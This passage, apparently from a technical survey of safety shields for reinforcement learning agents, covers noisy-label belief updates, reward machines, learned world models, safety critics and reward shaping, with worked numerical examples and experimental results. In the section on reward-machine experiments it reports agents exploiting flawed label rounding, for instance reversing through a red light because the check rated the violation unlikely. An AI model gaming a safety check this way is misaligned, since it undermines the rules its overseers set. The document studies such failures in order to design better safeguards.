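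Let b(s, q) be the probability that the environment is in state s and the monitor in state q, given all actions and readings so far. After action a and reading z, the update first advances the monitor and then follows the belief update from the previous section:

1. Advance the monitor. From the pair (s, q) it moves to next(q, L(s), a). This step uses the true label L(s), which the model specifies for every state.
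2. Move the environment from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′).
3. Weight each new pair by O(z | s′) and divide by the total N.

In one formula,

b′(s′, q′) = (1/N) · O(z | s′) · Σ b(s, q) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s, q) with next(q, L(s), a) = q′. The shields from the previous section can use these pairs as their states, although the number of states grows by a factor equal to the number of monitor states.

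Suppose the car arrives at a gate that is already open 10% of the time and otherwise stays shut while the car waits. The switch is wrong in 2% of readings, in either direction. Driving breaks the rule only if the gate is shut and the monitor is in *waiting*. After one "open" reading, the chance that the gate is open is

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 84.5%,

so driving carries a 15.5% risk. A second "open" reading lowers the risk to 0.4%, while a "shut" reading cancels the first one and returns the risk to 90%. With λ = 1%, the shield allows driving as soon as "open" readings outnumber "shut" readings by two. If the gate is in fact shut, this happens with a probability of only 0.04%, no matter how long the car waits. These figures assume independent errors. If the switch can stick, the model needs a separate state for a stuck switch.

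### Why separate label probabilities go wrong

Designers often have no model of the environment, only a classifier that gives a probability p(ℓ) for each label ℓ at each step. A tempting shortcut is to update the monitor's belief from these probabilities alone:

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · p(ℓ), summed over all q and ℓ with next(q, ℓ, a) = q′.

Li and colleagues call this independent belief updating. It treats each new label as independent of the monitor's current state. For the gate, if r is the probability of *released* and p the probability that the gate is open now, the formula becomes

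r′ = r + (1 − r) · p.

With the switch from the example, p is 84.5% after an "open" reading and 0.23% after a "shut" reading. The table shows the calculated probability that the gate has been open.

| Readings so far | Every reading taken as true | Separate label probabilities | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 100% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| open, shut | 100% | 84.5% | 10% |
| open, shut, shut | 100% | 84.6% | 0.2% |

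The gate did not move, so the two "shut" readings are evidence that the "open" reading was false. The shortcut cannot use this evidence, because r can never fall when *released* has no exit. Li and colleagues prove that better label probabilities don't solve the problem, using an automaton that has a state with no exit. The first observation leaves a 50% chance that the automaton has entered that state, and the next observation rules this out. The independent update still puts the chance at 50% or more, whatever label probabilities it receives.

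Small probabilities also add up. After 100 readings, all "shut", the shortcut gives a 20% chance that the gate has been open. After about 1,300, the chance reaches 95%, and a shield with λ = 5% would let the car drive at the gate even though every reading was "shut".

Parac and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method. In their office example, one detection means there is a 65% chance of a coffee machine. If the agent keeps walking into a wall and stays in the same cell, two more detections raise the calculated chance that it has collected coffee to 88% and then 96%, although nothing has changed.

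One remedy is to update the belief only on the first visit to each state. Li and colleagues note that this works in small grids but not in continuous environments, where the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state. *RM-VLM* combines each symbol's measured error rates with a state-dependent prior for the true label. If that prior reflects that an open gate stays open, a later "shut" reading counts as evidence against *released*.

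A more general remedy is to train a model to predict the probability of each automaton state directly from the whole history. Li and colleagues call this temporal dependency modelling. They use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and can learn that repeated readings of the same object are related. The network can in principle represent the correct belief in any POMDP, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training data, which must include the true automaton state at every step.

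### Monitors built on hidden Markov models

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks running programs against formal rules, have used the full-history calculation for many years. They represent the program as a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) credits Stoller and colleagues with extending the standard algorithm for such models to compute the probability that a run satisfies a temporal rule.

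Their framework also covers missing readings. As *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) explains, observed events advance the rule's automaton while monitoring is on. When monitoring is off, the framework uses the model's probabilities to update both the state estimate and the automaton. At the gate, this means skipping step 3 whenever the switch sends no reading. Repeated matrix multiplications made the original algorithm slow, especially with many long gaps.

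These probabilities depend on the model being correct, and *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that the earlier techniques do not produce conservative risk estimates. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses hidden Markov models with upper and lower bounds on the initial and transition probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal's interval shield instead bounds the probabilities of the readings.

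A designer can also do the belief calculation in advance. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) constructs a finite automaton that reads the observations and raises an alarm exactly when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. For a car that waits at the gate for a limited time, the automaton only has to track how far "open" readings outnumber "shut" readings. In general, the construction takes a lot of computation. Even checking that a given automaton makes no mistakes is coNP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

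### Evidence from reward machines

Most experiments on learning agents with uncertain labels use reward machines. A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels, as a monitor does, but outputs rewards when it changes state. For example, it may output a reward of 1 when a robot that has already collected gold reaches the depot.

A shield's monitor can use the same calculations to track the automaton's state, and it will be subject to the same errors. The success rates are harder to transfer, because an agent that receives the belief as an input can learn to compensate for errors in it, while a shield that compares the belief with a fixed threshold cannot. The experiments also measure reward, so they give no upper bound on the probability of a violation.

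Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the automaton: rounding each label to true or false, independent updating, and the history model. Apart from the gold-mining task, they used these three environments:

- In *Traffic Light*, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home, where it pays a penalty if it ran a red light on the way. It has only a forward-facing camera and cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction.
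- In *Kitchen*, the agent has to leave a house with three chores done. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the agent can only find out by entering the kitchen.
- In *Colour Matching*, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name, then enter a portal.

For each of these three, the researchers trained the labelling networks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. The agents received correct rewards during training but needed no correct labels afterwards. In the gold-mining task, the history model was a simple rule that updated the belief only on the first dig in a cell. The table shows the behaviour the agents learned in three of the tasks.

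| Task | Rounded labels | Independent updating | History model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and leaves for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside | enters and does the chores |

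*Traffic Light* is the closest to a safety problem. When the agent reverses, the light is usually less than 50% likely to be red, so rounding always gives "no violation". The agent learned to exploit this because reversing was faster. A shield that rounds its labels the same way would also allow the agent to reverse.

In *Kitchen*, independent updating treats each step outside the kitchen as a new 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, the calculated probability that it is done is 98%, so the agent has no reason to go in. Rounding works there by luck, because it turns 1/3 into "not done", so the agent has a reason to check.

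In all four environments, the history model learned about as fast as an agent with perfect labels and earned similar rewards. It also estimated the automaton's state more accurately than the other two methods on 100 test runs per environment. An agent with memory but no automaton made little progress in any environment. In *Colour Matching*, all three methods led to effective behaviour, although only the history model tracked the automaton accurately in random runs. The researchers think the agents learned to drive right up to a pillar, where the labels were less ambiguous.

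In *Traffic Light* and *Kitchen*, the researchers kept training the labelling networks on correctly labelled data from the agent's own runs, so the results do not show how well a fixed history model would work once the agent's behaviour differs from the training data. Li and colleagues also warn that the history model may perform poorly when some transitions of the automaton are rare in the data. For a shield, these rare transitions are often the ones that involve a hazard.

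They also tested GPT-4o as a labeller in *Traffic Light*, without training it for the task. With rounding and with independent updating, it was nearly as effective as their trained network. But the question was easy, since the model only had to name the colour of one grid cell.

### Learning the automaton itself from noisy labels

So far the designer has written the automaton and only its current state is uncertain. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced Prob-IRM, which also learns the automaton. In 2026 the same group, Parac and colleagues, extended it to neural-network policies and continuous environments. Prob-IRM alternates between training the agent and revising the automaton:

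1. The agent records a probability for each symbol at every step, calculated from the sensor's reading and error rates.
2. For each recorded run, the program draws several possible versions in which every symbol is definitely true or false. It draws likely values more often.
3. A logic-based learning program called ILASP searches for the automaton with the lowest total cost. Every rule in the automaton adds to the cost, and so does every sampled run that the automaton classifies wrongly.
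4. The agent trains with the new automaton, using independent belief updating. When the belief at the end of runs disagrees too much with the actual outcomes, the program learns a new automaton.

Because each misclassified run adds only a limited penalty, the program does not have to add a state to explain one false record. But it can also dismiss a rare, correct record as noise. If only a few runs end in a collision, the automaton with the lowest total penalty may leave the collision out. To counter this, Prob-IRM gives successful, failed and unfinished runs equal total weight, and its 2026 version also adds examples generated from the previous automaton. Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always finds out for certain whether a run succeeded or failed. A shield designer would need a similarly reliable source of this information, such as a bump sensor or a human supervisor.

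The tests used a grid-world office in which the agent must visit places in a given order and avoid decorations. In most experiments, only the sensor for the first required symbol was noisy. In the 2024 version, agents often did as well as agents given a handwritten automaton. When all three relevant sensors were noisy, the method worked reliably only if a detection was correct at least about 75% of the time. At 50%, learning did not finish within 24 hours.

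Parać and colleagues also compared belief updating with a fixed cut-off. When detections were correct 80% of the time, a cut-off of 70% worked well, but a cut-off of 90% rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing. The change was this sharp because all detections in the test had the same probability, and it would probably be more gradual with a classifier whose confidence varied.

The 2026 version matched handwritten automata in most tests, including three tasks with moving balls in continuous space. An earlier method that assumes correct labels did much worse when labels were noisy. When detections were correct 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, less well on four and very badly on five, because few recorded runs were free of errors.

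In one test with three noisy sensors, the learned automaton outperformed the correct handwritten one. The handwritten automaton could move straight to its final state if the sensors reported coffee and the office together, so every step added a little probability to that state, and the run ended early once the total reached 50%. The learned automaton accumulated probability more slowly. The handwritten automaton's overestimate is a gradual form of the gate error, and it shows that a correct rule can still track uncertain events poorly. Parac and colleagues report that such overestimation had little practical effect in their experiments, but a shield for the gate rule would permit driving based on the overestimate.

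Trained classifiers can be least accurate on the symbol that matters most for safety. When the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, neither the agents with learned automata nor those with handwritten ones reached the best possible performance. The classifier for decorations, the only objects the agent had to avoid, had the lowest average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), at 0.59, compared with 0.94 for the coffee classifier.

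## Estimating risk from experience when labels or a model are missing

The shields described so far need a labeller that reads symbols while the agent runs, a model of the environment, or both. A designer who has neither can let the agent learn from experience which actions lead to violations. Some signal must still mark the violations, at least during training, because otherwise the recorded runs would not show which outcomes were bad.

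At the junction, a moisture sensor under the robot would be enough. It detects when the robot has driven into a spill, though it can't detect one ahead. After 1,000 journeys on the short route, the records contain about 100 violations, each with the camera images taken just before. The robot can learn from these how likely a violation is for a given image, without anyone labelling the symbol "spill ahead". But it has to drive into about 100 spills to collect this data, which He and colleagues accept as a necessary sacrifice unless the agent can train on other data first.

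### Sampling futures in a learned simulator

He and colleagues call their method latent shielding. Goodall and Belardinelli developed it further in 2023 as approximate model-based shielding, or AMBS. Both methods repeat the same cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, at first at random, while a program records images, actions, rewards and the violation signal.
2. A world model trains on these records. It is a recurrent neural network that compresses everything observed so far into an internal ("latent") state and predicts the next internal state for any action.
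3. A violation predictor, trained together with the world model, learns to recognise internal states in which the agent has broken the rule.
4. The agent improves its policy inside the world model, where violations do no harm.
5. Before each real action, the shield samples many futures from the world model. Each one starts with the proposed action and continues with the agent's own policy.
6. The shield computes the share of futures in which the predictor reports a violation. If this share exceeds the risk threshold λ, the shield replaces the action.

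After training, the shield needs only the camera images. The methods differ in how they choose a replacement action. Latent shielding tries other actions until it finds one with a safe future, and picks an action at random if it finds none. AMBS takes the replacement from a backup policy trained only to avoid violations.

He et al. gave violations three times the weight of safe states when training the predictor. With this weighting, an ideal predictor predicts "unsafe" whenever the true probability of a violation exceeds 25%, instead of 50%. This reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms.

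If an untrained predictor classifies every state as unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the predictor never gets the data that would correct it. He et al. therefore introduced the shield gradually. In their grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode until the 20th, every second episode until the 30th, and every episode after that. Agents trained this way consistently earned more reward in their first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start, but they had no protection during the first 10.

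### How many futures to sample

Each sampled future either contains a violation or does not, so estimating the risk is like estimating the bias of a coin from m tosses. Suppose the simulator and the labels are exact. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − α if

m ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, this gives 200 × ln 200, or about 1,060 futures. The thresholds of interest at the junction are 1% and 2%, so an error of at most half a percentage point would be more appropriate, which takes about 106,000 futures.

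Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that covers the worst case, a risk near 50%, so small risks need fewer samples. If none of 512 futures contains a violation, the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the risk below 0.72% with 95% confidence. But very small samples are unreliable. With 20 futures and a threshold of 15%, an action with a true risk of 25% passes the check 23% of the time.

A learned simulator adds its own errors. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) extended the bound to continuous states and actions in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. They measure the simulator's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ, and require it to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state, where n is the number of steps in a future. The probability of any set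 of next states is then wrong by at most ε/(2n). Over n steps these errors add up to at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for sampling error. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of futures that must be sampled, to about 4,240 in the example.

Making the simulator accurate enough is far harder than drawing enough samples. For ε = 5 percentage points and n = 30 steps, each step's probabilities must be correct to within 0.083 percentage points. The 2023 paper also gives a pessimistic bound for simulators built by counting transitions. Under that bound, in a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, each action would have to be tried nearly 190 million times in a cell to reach this accuracy with 99% confidence.

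No comparable bound exists for a neural world model trained on images. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the training objective reduces an upper limit on the model's error, provided its internal state captures everything relevant in the history. But a designer cannot calculate the size of the remaining error, especially in states the agent has rarely visited.

In their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli sampled 512 futures per decision. They wanted a risk of at most 10% and allowed for an estimation error of 9 percentage points, so the shield replaced an action if more than 1% of the futures (six or more) contained a violation. Even if the world model had met the accuracy condition, 512 samples would guarantee this error margin with only 75% confidence.

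### What more samples cannot fix

The sampling bound assumes that the shield recognises every violation in a sampled future. Suppose instead that the simulator is exact, but the predictor catches only 80% of the futures that contain a violation and raises no false alarms. If the true risk is 10%, the shield's estimate settles at

0.8 × 10% = 8%.

With a million futures, the estimate lies within 0.16 percentage points of 8% with 99% confidence. A shield with λ = 9% would wrongly allow the action, and more sampling would make it do so more consistently. Dividing the estimate by 0.8 would correct it, but the designer would need to know how often the predictor misses violations in simulated futures, which have no true labels.

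Whether a shield can correct for missed violations depends on why they were missed. If the training signal misses 20% of violations at random, a well-trained predictor assigns a violating state an 80% probability of being unsafe, so a shield that treats anything above 50% as a violation catches them all. But if the moisture sensor never reacts to thin films of water, the predictor learns that thin films are safe, and changing the cut-off does not help.

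Longer futures are more likely to be wrongly flagged, because a single false alarm marks the whole future as unsafe. If the predictor wrongly flags one safe state in 1,000, and these errors are independent, it flags about 1.5% of safe 15-step futures. The Atari setting allows at most five flagged futures in 512, so the shield would then override a harmless agent at about three steps out of four.

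### Safety critics

Sampling long futures takes time, and the world model becomes less accurate with every simulated step. A safety critic estimates the risk directly. It is a learned function Q(x, a) for the probability of a later violation if the agent takes action a in state x and then follows a given policy π. For a violation within k steps, the exact values satisfy

Q_k(x, a) = Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) · R_{k−1}(x′),

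R_{k−1}(x′) = 1 if x′ is unsafe, and Q_{k−1}(x′, π(x′)) otherwise,

with Q_0 = 0. This resembles the recursion used in probabilistic model checking, except that it follows π instead of always taking the safest action. The critic does not need the transition probabilities P. After each real or simulated step from x to x′, the training program moves its estimate for (x, a) a little towards R(x′), and over many steps these small corrections average out to the probability.

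Many critics use a single function for all time horizons and multiply later risks by a discount factor γ below 1:

Q(x, a) = Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) · (1 if x′ is unsafe, γ · Q(x′, π(x′)) otherwise).

Discounting makes learning more stable, because each update shrinks the errors in the old estimates. Without it, and with no limit on the number of steps, the equation may have several solutions. If a robot can wait safely at a charging point forever, the undiscounted equation only sets the risk of waiting equal to itself, so any number satisfies it. An estimate that starts at 5% by mistake can stay there.

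The disadvantage of discounting is that the value is no longer a probability. A violation on the next step counts fully, but one on the 21st step is multiplied by γ²⁰. At γ = 0.95, a certain violation counts as 36% on the 21st step and 9.9% on the 46th. A shield with λ = 10% would therefore allow an action that is certain to cause a violation on the 46th step.

Discounting can also make a backup policy choose the option more likely to end in a violation. At γ = 0.95, a certain violation on the 21st step has a discounted risk of 0.36, so the policy chooses it over a 40% risk of violation now followed by permanent safety, which has a discounted risk of 0.40.

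### Combining critics with sampled futures

AMBS simulates 15 steps and uses a critic to extend the lookahead to T = 30. A violation has cost C, discounted by a factor of γ for each step before it occurs. The shield counts a simulated future as safe if its total discounted cost, including the critic's estimate for the remaining steps, is less than γ^(T−1) · C. A violation that is certain to occur within T steps has a discounted cost of at least this much, so discounting alone doesn't make it count as safe.

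The correction fails when the critic's value is an average over several outcomes. Suppose every simulated future ends just before a bridge that collapses half the time. The critic's value is then at most 0.5C. At γ = 0.99, the cut-off is 0.99²⁹ · C, or about 0.75C, so the shield counts every future as safe and estimates the risk as zero. To detect the danger, the shield would have to turn the critic's value into a probability for each future or simulate the crossing.

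*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shielding method of the same name. The version for small, finite environments avoids ordinary discounting. Its critic uses the recursion for Q_k above, with a separate table for each number of remaining steps. Its backup policy uses "eventual discounting", which discounts costs only after a violation. Every run with a violation then has the same total cost however late the violation comes, so minimising the expected cost minimises the probability of a violation. The critic still has a limited horizon, and the proofs assume that the danger of any action that is too risky becomes apparent within that horizon. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will crash within a few seconds.

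### Errors from approximation and from a changing policy

In a large environment, a neural network replaces the table, and the critic's value for one state depends on similar states. If violations are rare in the data, the network may give a dangerous state the low risk of the safe states around it. The network's training targets also include its own estimates, so an error near a hazard spreads back to the states that lead there.

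Choosing the lowest of several uncertain risk estimates adds a bias towards optimism. Suppose four actions each have a true risk of 5%, and each estimate is independently either 1% or 9% with equal probability. The lowest of the four estimates averages 1.5%, so a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate will usually take much more risk than estimated.

AMBS introduces a similar bias on purpose. It trains two critics and uses the lower value, because overestimated risks would make the shield too strict. If two estimates of a 5% risk have the same errors of 4 percentage points in either direction, the lower one averages 3%. Reinforcement learning commonly uses the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimating rewards, but for risks the higher estimate would be the cautious choice.

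A critic's risk estimate also depends on the policy the agent is assumed to follow, which keeps changing as the agent learns. If the agent discovers a shortcut past a stairwell and its risk rises from 2% to 20%, a critic trained on equal amounts of old and new experience gives an estimate of 11%. AMBS keeps its critics' estimates more current by training them on futures simulated with the current policy, but the critics still need time to adjust.

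AMBS assumes the agent's own policy will continue, while RECREG assumes the backup policy will take over. Suppose the agent enters a corridor beside the stairwell, and its policy would drive into the stairwell 30% of the time, but the backup policy never would. At λ = 10%, AMBS blocks the corridor. RECREG allows it, because the backup policy can still steer away later. RECREG gives the agent more freedom, but safety then depends on the backup policy being as good as the critic estimates and on the shield intervening in time at every later step.

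### Tests of latent shielding and AMBS

He et al. tested latent shielding in two kinds of environment. In a grid world, which the agent observed as images, it collected targets and avoided red squares for 500 steps per episode. In *Cliff Driver*, a car had to stop close to a cliff edge, and at each step its controls could stick and repeat the last action. The table gives averages over five training runs.

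| Environment | Training violations, no shield | Training violations, latent shield | Violations per test episode, no shield | Violations per test episode, latent shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| Grid, generated layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 | 33.7 | 4.5 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

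The latent shield helped much more after training than during it, especially in the grid with generated layouts, where training violations fell by only 8%. He et al. also tested an earlier shield that looks ahead using the environment's real program instead of a learned simulator. It prevented every violation in both grid worlds but allowed 0.22 violations per test episode in the harder cliff task, about as many as the latent shield.

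Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games. They compared it with DreamerV3, the same learning algorithm without a shield, and with a version of DreamerV3 that adds an adaptive penalty for violations. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The table shows total violations during training.

| Game | No shield | Penalty | AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
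| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, and its best scores were about as high as the others' or higher. In *Seaquest* its best score was 145,550, compared with 4,860 without a shield. In these games, avoiding violations usually also helps the agent score. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Rainbow, an algorithm with neither a shield nor a world model, had 108,000 violations in *Enduro*, fewer than AMBS.

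Safety and reward conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks where the shortest way to a goal often leads through a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli tested plain AMBS there in 2024, its results were very uneven. They suspect that the agent kept steering towards the hazard while the shield kept braking, so the robot made no progress towards the goal.

They solved this by penalising violations in the agent's own training. They tried a simple penalty and two more elaborate ones that also reduce the reward signal from unsafe behaviour. In the task *PointGoal1*, AMBS with the simple penalty had 9,354 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for DreamerV3 with an adaptive penalty and no shield. Its average reward per episode was slightly lower (17.3 compared with 19.2). In the harder *PointGoal2*, AMBS again had fewer violations (29,720 compared with 52,157), but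 its reward was 10.6 compared with 15.8. These are averages over five runs. In a test ten times as long, the agent with the simple penalty appeared to become unstable, while those with the elaborate penalties did not.

### Recovery-based shielding

RECREG addresses a missing model, but it assumes a correct labelling function and a monitor for the safety rule. Of its three versions, one is given the transition probabilities, one estimates them by counting, and one learns only a critic. With a faulty labeller, the critic would learn the probability of a reported violation instead of a real one.

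RECREG also sets the value of blocked actions to zero, so that the agent learns to stop proposing them. This requires rewards that are never negative. If a robot receives −1 for every step, a blocked action valued at zero looks better than any safe one.

To keep the risk of a whole run within a limit, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step a risk allowance, and the allowances add up to no more than that limit. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the current allowance. They state that the run's risk then stays within the limit, provided that following the backup policy from the start would also keep it there.

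Their proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first allows one of the agent's actions. The two icy cells from earlier show the effect. Suppose the limit is 5.5%, with an allowance of 0.4% for the first cell and 5.1% for the second. Even slow driving has a risk of 1.99% in the first cell, so the backup policy takes over and drives slowly, with a 1% chance of slipping. In the second cell, fast driving has a risk of 5%, and the shield allows it. The total risk is

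1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%,

which exceeds the limit. The correct upper bound is the sum of the allowances plus the backup policy's risk at the start. A designer can restore the guarantee by subtracting that initial risk from the limit before dividing up the rest, much as the optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues does.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two versions without known probabilities in nine small tasks, with ten training runs each. Their tables show each version below its safety target in four of the nine tasks, although they report that both met the target in almost all cases. Many of the shortfalls were small. In three tasks in the *Colour Bomb V2* grid world, the version that learns only a critic was safe in about 98% of episodes instead of 99%, but this still meant about twice as many violations as permitted.

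*Mini Pacman* was harder. The target was again 99%, but this version was safe in only 89.4% of episodes. The version that counts transitions was safe in 98.4%, though its average return was only 0.06, compared with 0.91, so most of its safety came from not doing the task. The proofs of convergence assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which no finite training run can do.

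For image-based tasks, RECREG uses a world model like the one in AMBS. The world model's memory also replaces the monitor while the shield checks simulated futures. One rule in *Seaquest* required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the world model had to learn this time limit from training examples. Those examples come from a real monitor, so one false reading that moves the monitor to *error* marks every later step of that run as a violation unless the designer resets the monitor.

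The image-based version has no comparable guarantee in practice. It uses a fixed allowance of 1% per step, which adds up to far more than 100% over a 1,000-step episode. It also samples only 512 futures per decision, but its own bound would require more than 100,000 for the stated error of one percentage point.

RECREG performed similarly to AMBS. Under the time-limit rule in *Seaquest*, RECREG reduced violations by 86% and AMBS by 89% compared with an unshielded agent, and RECREG's average score was slightly higher than AMBS's (2,700 compared with 2,480). In three Safety Gym tasks, RECREG reduced the violation rate by 89% to 96% compared with no shield, but reward fell by 22% in the easiest task and by about 60% in the other two. Both shields roughly doubled training time.

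## Estimating the distance to the goal and planning with it

A shield removes unsafe actions, but it does not help the agent find its reward among the actions that remain. This hardly matters when accidents also reduce the reward, as in *Seaquest*, where a submarine without oxygen stops scoring. But in banking or medicine, rules often forbid the quickest way to the reward. For example, a financial adviser must not recommend a product before finding out what the customer wants. Such a rule adds steps to the conversation, and a learning agent must discover them all by trial and error before it earns any reward.

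*Learning to Behave* (den Hengst, 2023) argues that the effect of a rule depends on how it changes the length of the shortest route to the goal. The best safe policy can never earn more than the best policy overall, because the safe policies are a subset of all policies. A safe agent can do as well as an unsafe one if the rule leaves the shortest route unchanged, but if the rule makes that route longer, the safe agent can expect less reward and must learn a longer sequence of actions.

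### Planning for Potential

In 2022, den Hengst and three colleagues published Planning for Potential, a method that aims to speed up learning under such rules by giving the agent a small extra reward whenever it gets closer to the goal. It uses the product model that Alshiekh and colleagues' shield already needs. The designer adds only a goal, written as a set of symbols that the labels of the current state and the chosen action must together contain.

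The distance d(g) is the fewest steps in which the agent could reach the goal from product state g, using only actions that the shield allows. A breadth-first search finds it for every state:

1. Give distance 1 to each state in which the next action can reach the goal.
2. Give distance 2 to each remaining state from which an allowed action can lead to a state with distance 1.
3. Continue with 3, 4 and so on until no further state gets a number. The goal is out of reach from any state left over.

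The thesis lists a recursive procedure instead. The procedure does not record which states it has visited, so it would never finish on a model where some action, such as an unnecessary push of the gate button, leaves the state unchanged.

The method then turns distances into potentials. With g₀ as the initial state and c as a positive constant,

Φ(g) = c · (d(g₀) − d(g)).

When the agent moves from g to g′ and earns reward r, the learning algorithm receives

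r′ = r + γ · Φ(g′) − Φ(g),

where γ is the discount factor. Adding rewards of this form is called potential-based reward shaping.

For the car in the parking lot, the goal is the symbol "outside". The car reaches this goal by taking any action after it has left the lot, so even the state outside the lot has distance 1.

| Model state, monitor state | Fewest steps to the goal | Potential |
|---|---|---|
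| shut, waiting | 3 | 0 |
| open, waiting | 2 | c |
| open, released | 2 | c |
| outside, released | 1 | 2c |

A push that opens the gate lowers the distance from 3 to 2. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, the agent gets an extra reward of 0.95 for it. An unnecessary second push leaves the distance at 2 and reduces the reward by 0.05, while driving out adds 0.9. Without shaping, the agent would get no reward until it completed the whole sequence.

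The constant c sets the size of these rewards. One suggestion in the thesis is to divide an estimate of the largest possible reward by the initial distance, which gives c = 1/3 at the gate if the goal is worth 1. The program can also estimate c during training from the average cost of a transition in the product model.

The fewest-step distance is optimistic because it assumes that every uncertain action succeeds. If a push opens the gate only 10% of the time, the car needs ten pushes on average, but its distance is still 3. Den Hengst acknowledges that in such cases the agent rarely experiences the route that the extra rewards are based on, so the rewards help less.

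### Tests in a grid and in a bank

The first test used a grid world from Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent had to visit four areas in order while avoiding marked cells, and it earned a reward of 1 only at the end. Agents with Planning for Potential learned a good route sooner than both shielded and unshielded agents without it, but all of them eventually found the best route. The choice of c hardly mattered. Its true value was about 0.008, but agents learned quickly with both c = 0.00001 and c = 2. Both settings did better than estimating c during training, which required collecting data first.

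The second test was a simulated conversation in which an agent recommended a banking product. The agent had 38 actions, and its state had 136 yes-or-no features. It received a reward of -1 for each turn and 20 for a successful conversation. Two domain experts helped turn a real regulatory document into six temporal-logic rules. Before recommending anything, the agent had to know the customer's objective, explain why it needed to analyse the customer's profile, disclose that profile and wait for the customer to verify it. The other rules covered products outside the customer's risk profile and the explanation of expected results.

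For each setting, den Hengst trained five agents on 30,000 conversations. The table shows their averages on test conversations.

| Agent | Accuracy | Violation rate | Turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 65.8% | 80.2% | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| No shield, with Planning for Potential | 79.6% | 74.0% | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Shield | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.9 | −11.9 |
| Shield and Planning for Potential | 79.2% | 0.0% | 10.0 | 5.8 |

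The plain shielded agent obeyed every rule but never completed the task, probably because it was unlikely to find the right steps by chance. An agent that chooses at random from 38 actions has about a 1% chance of taking three particular ones within ten turns, and it would still have to recommend the right product afterwards. The extra rewards guided the agent through these preliminary steps but did not make it safe. The unshielded agent with Planning for Potential still had a violation rate of 74%.

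### What the method assumes about labels

Both tests used correct labels. The method needs labels at every step to update the product state and look up that state's distance to the goal, so a wrong label gives the agent the wrong extra reward.

In the closing chapter of the thesis, den Hengst writes that a fully accurate labelling function may not always be available. He expects designers would then need either probabilistic model checking or a different kind of shield. The product state would become a random variable, which complicates the distance to the goal. He suggests reinforcement learning could estimate the expected distance, but leaves the question of whether this would work to further study.

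In the noisy gate switch example from an earlier section, the gate is open with probability 84.5% after one "open" reading. The fewest-step distance is 2 if the gate is open and 3 if it is closed, so the expected distance is about 2.16. This average accounts for uncertainty about the current state, but not for the chance that a later push fails.

### Computing the expected number of steps

If the transition probabilities are known, a model checker can compute the expected distance D(x) from each product state:

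D(x) = 0 if the agent has reached the goal,

D(x) = minₐ [1 + Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) · D(x′)] otherwise,

where a ranges over the actions that the shield allows. If each push opens the gate with probability 10%, the expected distance from the shut gate satisfies

D = 1 + 0.9 · D + 0.1 · 2,

which gives 12 steps instead of 3.

This is a stochastic shortest path problem. The standard theory assumes that the agent can reach the goal from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) points out that this assumption excludes catastrophic events such as a plane crash. It defines three classes of problem that allow dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach the goal. A shield can create new dead ends by blocking every route from a state to the goal.

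*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes how to find dead ends by maximising the probability of reaching the goal. The algorithm assigns a cost of −1 to reaching the goal and 0 to every other step. If the lowest achievable total cost from a state is 0, that state is a dead end. The designer should run this check first, because the expected distance is infinite wherever the agent cannot avoid some chance of a dead end.

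### Learning the expected number of steps

Without transition probabilities, the agent can learn the distance from experience by paying a cost of 1 per step. After taking action a in state x and arriving in x′, it updates its estimate:

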